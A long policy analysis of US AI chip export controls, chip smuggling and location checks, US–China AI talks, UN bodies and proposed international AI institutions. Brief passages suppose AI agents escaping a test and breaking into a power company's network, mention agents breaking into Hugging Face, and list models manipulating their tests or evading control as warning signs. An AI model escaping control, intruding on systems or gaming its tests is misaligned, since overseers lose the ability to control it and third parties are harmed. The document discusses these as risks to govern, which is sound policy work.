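The American controls on AI chips are the only system in force that restricts frontier development in another country. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, has applied them to China since October 2022, without China's consent and without inspectors in Chinese data centres. Because the controls limit who may have the chips rather than what anyone may train, they restrict Chinese laboratories but not American ones, regardless of how cautious each laboratory is.

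### The chokepoints

The controls are possible because very few companies can do the hardest steps in making an AI chip:

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip design** | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| **Lithography machines** | ASML | Netherlands |
| **Leading-edge fabrication** | TSMC | Taiwan |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

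Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells them. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories rely on older machines that use 193-nanometre light and have to expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without this memory, even a fast processor is idle most of the time.

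These monopolies may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Much of this supply chain lies outside the United States, so American officials rely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to items made abroad. The rule covers an item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC uses American machines throughout its factories, and engineers design nearly all advanced chips with American software, so US export law covers almost every advanced AI chip.

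If a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and hires TSMC to make it, TSMC needs an American licence, even though nothing leaves the United States. If TSMC goes ahead without one, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine it or cut it off from the machines, spare parts and software it needs to keep running. In 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over chips it made that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei.

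The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign-produced direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. A month later, the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied the direct product rule to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS rescinded most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

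This power depends on the factory needing American supplies, so it is strong against TSMC but weak against a Chinese factory that has already lost access to them and learned to operate without them.

### What China may buy

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 36,000.

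American policy on which of these chips China may have has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| **October 2023** | BIS tightens the limits, and Nvidia later designs a weaker chip, the H20, to comply |
| **April 2025** | BIS requires a licence for the H20 as well |
| **July 2025** | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits imports |
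| **January 2026** | BIS begins to consider H200 sales case by case |
| **November 2026** | BIS restricts renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

The January change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A chip's sales to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States. The United States collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the country on their way from Taiwan to China.

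BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. Most of the approved chips do not seem to have reached mainland China, because Beijing held them back to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

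If one company had all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, it could perform 10^26 operations in five days, while a company with 10,000 would need more than nine months.

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A senior House Republican published the defence bill on 8 December, with measures to further restrict China's access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

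### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia B200 chip could rent one in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated rented computing power like remote use of software, so the data centre needed no licence to provide it. But the BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that selling chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence wherever the company puts them, including in its own data centres abroad.

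In November BIS closed part of the rental gap. Sellers now need a licence to ship chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H100s, which can perform almost 10^25 operations in a year. BIS did not declare renting itself to be an export.

The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because Lutnick considers those countries more likely to pass chips on. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters.

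A determined company can still get around the rule. It could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, although BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to share work. It could also use a front company with no visible Chinese parent, or move its headquarters to Singapore. BIS expects sellers to investigate who owns their customers, but a seller that profits from a deal has little reason to do so thoroughly.

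### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many banned chips have reached China, but two studies have made careful estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The study simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a front cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some to China. As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

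Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two methods. Adding up the chips that indictments and journalists said had disappeared from legal trade gave a median of about 530,000, and multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales gave about 700,000.

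The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be

282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000

The estimate would be only 176,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent, and 1.4 million if they had found 10 per cent. The two studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS.

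Even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled chips matters for a future agreement. Smugglers have little reason to declare these chips, and 800 hidden chips could be enough to break a limit of 10^25 operations.

### Catching and punishing smugglers

The largest prosecution concerns employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the rest went to China.

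Inspections have not always worked. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

Smuggling AI chips is also profitable. Epoch AI estimates that they resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so $100 million worth of servers yields a profit of $50 million to $100 million before expenses. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the deal, or $200 million here. If authorities catch one deal in four and always impose the maximum, the expected fine is $50 million, which only just cancels the profit at the lower resale price. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so a Chinese developer that buys them risks little more than losing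 its money.

BIS has few resources to enforce the controls. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget. It recommended more funding for the agency, rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets a chip's owner prove where the chip is.

### Checking a chip's location

Such software can use the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

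maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can only delay the reply, and an accomplice near Singapore can't produce it without the chip's key. Copying a serial number onto another server would no longer fool an inspector, because that server would also need the key to sign the reply.

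A slow reply proves much less, because signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, take indirect routes and wait in queues. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Malaysia or from Shenzhen, so inspectors would have to try again or send someone to look. The method also needs great precision near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within one millisecond to rule China out, and the chip might take that long to sign the reply.

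The check locates a chip's key, so if someone extracts it, a device in Malaysia can respond for a chip in China. A chip that doesn't respond may be smuggled, broken or offline. The check also can't show who is using a chip or for what, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass every time.

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require some check of this kind on exported chips. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and could choose among signals from the chips, inspections and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which would give smugglers time to move chips. Rehman has no legal training,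 but the serial-number trick shows why her objection matters.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing. Whatever method the department chose, it would miss most of the chips already in China.

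### Have the controls slowed China?

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's total and roughly matched what xAI alone owned at the time. All of China therefore had roughly three times as much as one American company. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

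China's production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Each is roughly 80 per cent as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of the 22 million that Epoch AI's figures imply the world had at the end of 2025. But domestic chips now lead the market within China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

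Yet China's best models are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The true gap is larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

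A three-month lag between Chinese and American models is hard to explain if computing power is decisive. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year. A Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's computing power, but otherwise equally capable, would need t years to match today's American models, where 6^t = 10. That gives t = 1.29, or more than 15 months. Chinese developers must therefore have more than a tenth of their rivals' computing power, or be making up for the shortage in other ways, such as training on the answers of American models or concentrating their chips on a few projects.

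The controls may still have delayed China by months, though nobody can observe such a delay. They also affect more than model training, because companies need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Once AI does most AI research, the number of chips a company has will determine how many AI researchers it can run at once. On that view, the controls will matter most then, in the stage of the race that most worries safety researchers.

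Changes in policy may matter more than smuggling. BIS approved 879,000 chips in six months, more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. If China had let the approved chips in, its computing power would have grown by almost half.

### Published weights

Chip controls cannot recall a model that a developer has already published. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone can copy the file, and the developer has no list of who did. US export law generally doesn't cover technology that is already public.

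Chip controls limit how many copies of such a model people can run, but they don't prevent people from running one. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough for a model of that size. A single server would be hard for export officials to catch, and a user could rent one legally in many countries. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computation than building it.

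Open-weight models limit how long any rule on closed models can work. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, and Congress made American companies hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills for a year, an equally skilled open-weight model would be freely available months before the year was over. The delay would still give software companies time to fix weaknesses. But to keep those skills out of circulation, a government would have to stop every capable developer, including those in China, from publishing models that have them.

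Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers without access to a frontier company can study the models, and businesses and governments can use them without depending on a foreign supplier. A rule that applied only to models that exceeded a certain level of danger in tests would preserve most of these benefits, but the United States and China would have to agree on the test.

### Leverage or provocation?

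Supporters think the controls make an agreement with China more likely. Washington has more to bargain with while it is ahead and has chips that China needs, which it could offer in exchange for inspections and limits on training. A lead also gives the United States time to negotiate, since it can slow down without immediately falling behind. For this reason, Amodei wants to keep the controls during talks. Registering chips is also easiest while a few factories outside China make nearly all of them.

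Opponents argue that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and will see limits on AI the same way. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected in July to the three bills now attached to the defence bill. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after BIS announced its remote-access rule. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. That would end the American advantage, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories.

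Although Chinese companies wanted the H200s that Washington offered, Beijing refused most of them, leaving chips waiting in Hong Kong. Offering more chips may therefore win fewer concessions than supporters of the idea expect, at least while China is trying to build up its own industry. The offer might win more if it included Blackwell chips or ASML's best machines, which China can't yet replace.

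Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, have argued that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them, which could be a middle course between sales and a ban. The operator of an American-controlled data centre could cut off a Chinese customer that broke an agreement, but nobody can switch off a chip that has already been sold. In November, however, BIS restricted rentals as well. If Congress now enacts a Blackwell ban, the president will be unable to offer those chips to China for at least 18 months, unless the final text lets him waive the ban.

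## US–China talks, the United Nations and proposed international bodies

The United States and China began to talk about the dangers of AI during their dispute over chips. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first one in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments have since agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

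### The September agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results. Under the seventh item, the two countries set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

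The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announces the same dialogue and channel as the Chinese list, and differs mainly in terminology. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Both documents are about AI in general.

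Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Stan writes that at talks before the visit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither side had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

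The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good model for filling these gaps. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. It obliges a state to report when and where an accident happened, its likely cause, and how far the radioactivity may spread. An AI version could require a government to report which model was involved, which systems it had entered, whether copies were still running, and how to block them.

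Suppose agents from an American company escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might mistake this for an American attack. A prompt warning with technical details could prevent retaliation, so in the earlier game the channel would lower f, the chance of a false accusation. It would barely raise d, the chance of detecting a violation, because neither government has to report a secret training run. A state that had attacked deliberately could also use the channel to claim that the attack was an accident.

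Direct calls between governments only work if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What has followed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the talks. On 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because two governments can't agree on what level of capability is dangerous until they measure capability in similar ways. In September, the Center for American Progress had urged officials to discuss, in particular, the risk of losing control of frontier models.

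Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS restricted chip rentals. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's longer Chinese account, Trump names superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue promised for that month.

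Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later in the interview that "no major military operation" should start without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A warship that shoots down incoming missiles automatically would break the first rule but probably not the second. Xinhua's accounts contain neither version, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement. Until they publish this one, Bessent's remarks are only weak evidence of a Chinese commitment.

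The two leaders' next meeting is at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### China's objections and its own proposal

China supports talks on safety but rejects a slowdown led by American companies. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, argues against such a slowdown and quotes analysts who say that the leading companies want rules only they can afford to follow, and that Amodei's support for chip controls shows he wants to preserve an American lead. The article also lists Anthropic's very large contracts for computing power, which are hard to reconcile with wanting to slow down.

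These are fair reasons to doubt the companies' motives. But the newspaper has its own reason to promote Chinese models, and the article does not address whether agents like those that broke into Hugging Face are dangerous.

Trump rejected the slowdown on the same day as Guo, writing that the only guardrail America needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, who thinks Xi wants a serious dialogue on frontier safety but that an agreement is "a long way" off. The two countries have yet to agree on which models to test and how. Amodei expects some agreements to be much easier than others, and told CBS that the bare minimum is a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

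Since August 2023, China's domestic rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public. The rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, which leaves the same gap as in the EU's law. A company could use a model internally to design its successor without an assessment.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, with its headquarters provisionally in that city. He presented it as a way to share the technology with poorer countries and coordinate national rules, not as a way to inspect AI development or limit training. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at its annual conference in Shanghai a year later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*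 (2026) describes China as seeking to build an alternative set of institutions. Such a body could give countries without a frontier company more influence, but it can't restrain a race if one of the two main competitors stays out.

### What the United Nations can do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research for governments once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel can't demand documents or enter a laboratory, and the Dialogue can't make binding rules. According to Brookings, participants in the summer's AI meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the government safety institutes, but saw obstacles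 to collecting the data.

The panel can still influence how dangerous governments think the race is, which helps determine whether they hold back in the game described earlier. A scientific assessment could bring Washington's and Beijing's estimates closer together, but only if both trusted the panel, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to halt recursive self-improvement. On 21 September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and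 Hugging Face head Clément Delangue then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

That week produced no binding rule. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later insisted that even the talks with China must not "drift toward global governance".

UN rule-making is also slow when governments disagree. They took up autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention in 2013 and needed 13 years to decide to start drafting rules. At that pace, talks on superintelligence that began in 2026 would not reach the drafting stage until 2039.

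*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a Geneva foundation that trains diplomats and officers, recommends starting small. It argues that the rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures such as incident reporting. History supports this, but the growth often took decades, which is a serious problem if AI companies are right about how soon their models will build their own successors.

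### Four designs for an international body

Researchers have proposed stronger institutions than either the UN's or China's. The main designs differ in what they would control:

| | Inspectorate | Certification | Joint laboratory | Shared warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Any state | States that regulate their AI companies | States that give up their own projects | The United States and China first |
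| **Main power** | Visits sites and reports violations | Certifies countries, and members restrict trade with the rest | Has the sole right to build advanced AI | Members slow down when agreed signs appear |
| **Likely funding** | Members' dues | Members' dues | Member governments | Each side's own monitoring budget |
| **Weakest step** | Punishing a great power | Refusing to trade with a great power | Getting rivals to hand over their projects | Agreeing that a sign has appeared |

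### The nuclear inspectorate as a model

Supporters of an inspectorate usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues that inspectors can monitor computing power much as they monitor uranium. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, suggests that inspectors could also check a developer's test results and how it uses its models.

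The IAEA audits states' nuclear material. A state declares what it has, and inspectors weigh it, seal containers and install cameras to detect the loss of a "significant quantity". That is roughly what a first bomb requires, either 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. States that accept an additional protocol also let inspectors visit undeclared places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the agency's board of 35 countries finds a violation, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

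Measurement errors are a problem even when inspectors can weigh the material. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would handle 1,000 "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. A 1 per cent error could hide ten of them. The IAEA therefore uses cameras and seals as well as scales, and AI inspectors would similarly need more than power readings.

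The IAEA's worst failures came from undeclared sites and from states that stopped cooperating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret bomb programme partly at a complex that inspectors visited regularly, where they looked only at the declared material. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency did better in North Korea, where its samples exposed false plutonium records in 1992. But North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had raised the chance of detection (d), but nobody was willing to impose a large enough penalty (P).

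A more basic problem with copying the nuclear system is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States and China have voluntarily opened some civilian sites but keep their weapons programmes closed. An exact copy for AI would not require inspections in these two countries, which matter most. Both could also veto any penalty in the Security Council.

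Chips differ from uranium in ways that mostly make inspection harder. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other. A count can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Significant quantities, the amounts of nuclear material treated as enough for a bomb, have stayed the same for decades. If bomb-making had improved as fast as AI training, at sixfold a year, the 8 kilograms for plutonium would have shrunk to 37 grams in three years.

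Advanced chips are easier to monitor at the source than uranium, because only a few factories can make them, while many countries have uranium deposits. An inspectorate would therefore do best to start at those factories and assume it can't count model weights.

Funding is a smaller problem. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI inspectorate with a few hundred inspectors would be cheap for either the United States or China. But a government that pays such a large share can cripple the agency by withholding its dues.

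### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules met an international standard. Members would pass laws banning imports whose production involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also withhold chips and other materials for building AI from that country.

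This avoids sending foreign inspectors into every company, and it has working precedents. American law bans shrimp from countries that the State Department hasn't certified as protecting sea turtles. Judges at the World Trade Organization first ruled that the United States was applying the ban unfairly, then accepted a revised version in 2001. The United States also downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American flights until Mexico improved its oversight two years later.

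Mexico had far more to lose than the United States. A ban on Chinese goods would also hurt the countries that import them, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that they would impose it. In the earlier game, if members impose the 5-point penalty only half the time, it deters violations only as much as a certain penalty of 2.5 points, so inspectors have to catch more than 40 per cent of violations instead of more than 20 per cent. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a factory had used a forbidden model to design a car part.

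The design works well against a smaller country that shelters a reckless company. It might also work against a company that leaves California for a country without AI laws, if the company wants to sell to certified countries. It is less suited to a laboratory that wants only to build superintelligence, because the laboratory would have nothing to export until it succeeded.

### One laboratory for the world

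Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure, jointly funded laboratory. The laboratory would focus on safety, and member states would share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

The case for a single joint laboratory is that it would end the race instead of supervising it. With no competitor, the laboratory could stop for a year without falling behind. It might also not need to match the spending of today's companies, which would be difficult. The physics laboratory CERN, the usual model for joint research, costs its members about $1.5 billion a year, while Alphabet alone invested about 60 times as much in 2025, mainly in data centres and equipment.

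Rivals would have to hand over their most valuable projects to an international laboratory at the start. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear facilities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system worked, and the Soviet Union refused. The leading AI state would likewise have to give up its lead first or ask others to trust it. The host country could also seize the laboratory once it succeeded, and would gain something more valuable than anything its own companies might have built.

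Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left out how governments might agree on the moratorium and enforce it. They also assumed that the laboratory can make advanced AI safe, an assumption that Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not accept.

### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact can work without trust. Rivals should not try to negotiate a permanent speed limit, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues. They should agree on warning signs, and on which development work to slow or pause when those signs appear. Her examples include:

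- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods that make it harder for people to see what a model is doing

The two governments would have to slow or stop development before a model could copy itself or evade control, because after that it may be too late. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each government does better by complying, which is the condition d × P > 1. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants could supply part of the evidence, but Wagman points out that they would not by themselves show Washington what was happening in Beijing.

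Her proposal suits the current talks best because it begins with dangers that both governments say they want to avoid. Acting in time would be harder. Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks rose from zero to 26 per cent in seven months, or nearly 4 percentage points a month. If the share kept growing at that rate, it would go from 40 per cent to 50 in less than three months. If the warning came at 40 per cent, the two governments would have only that long to check the figure, agree on what it meant and get the companies to respond.

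The United States and China would also have to decide who slows down. If only the country that reaches a warning sign has to slow down, the leader does so first and its rival catches up, which Washington would resist. If both have to, the country behind must slow down because of the leader's progress, and either side could suspect the other of raising a false alarm to gain time. A compromise would be for the leader to pause while the other side continues up to the same level, and then to hold both there until safety researchers catch up.

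Wagman takes part of her inspiration from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where she chaired a working group. FATF's standards are non-binding, and it has no police or courts. Its members review one another's controls on money laundering and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries as riskier. Even so, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on the "grey list" cuts capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

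FATF's grey list hurts some countries more than others. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) attributes FATF's uneven results to politics rather than to the legal status of its standards. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that in December 2026 FATF and two other bodies concluded that the United States falls short in combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The finding shows that a review can criticise a great power, but punishing one is harder. Banks can hardly avoid the country that issues the dollar, and FATF has never put the United States or China on its grey list.

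### Making an agreement binding

The United States could adopt any of these designs through a formal treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for the first limits on Soviet and American missiles. A political commitment, like the September understandings with China, is the fastest option because it needs no vote, but it is also the easiest to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took that form, and Trump left it in 2018.

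Under any of these forms, Congress would normally have to pass a law making it a crime to exceed the agreed limit before an American prosecutor could act against Anthropic or OpenAI, so one of the bills already before Congress could become part of an international deal. China's leaders can impose rules on their companies faster, but because China lacks independent courts and a free press, foreigners would find it harder to tell whether officials were enforcing those rules.

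The UN Security Council can bind every member state, including those that refuse to sign an AI treaty. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, which orders all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every government to stop companies on its territory from training models above a set limit. The resolution would need the consent of all five permanent members, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree first. They could then impose the limit on everyone else far more easily than on each other, because either could veto the Council's response to its own violation.

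## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The United States and China can each veto a UN response to their own violations, so each may have to rely on its own power to stop the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue that a government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would threaten to disable the rival's project, and that fear of such attacks would discourage any state from trying to get far ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

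The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The argument has five premises:

1. A government would see a rival's large lead in AI as a threat to its survival.
2. It could observe the rival's progress well enough to know when to act.
3. It could disable the rival's project in time.
4. It could do this without starting a wider war.
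5. Each government knows all this about the other and holds back as a result.

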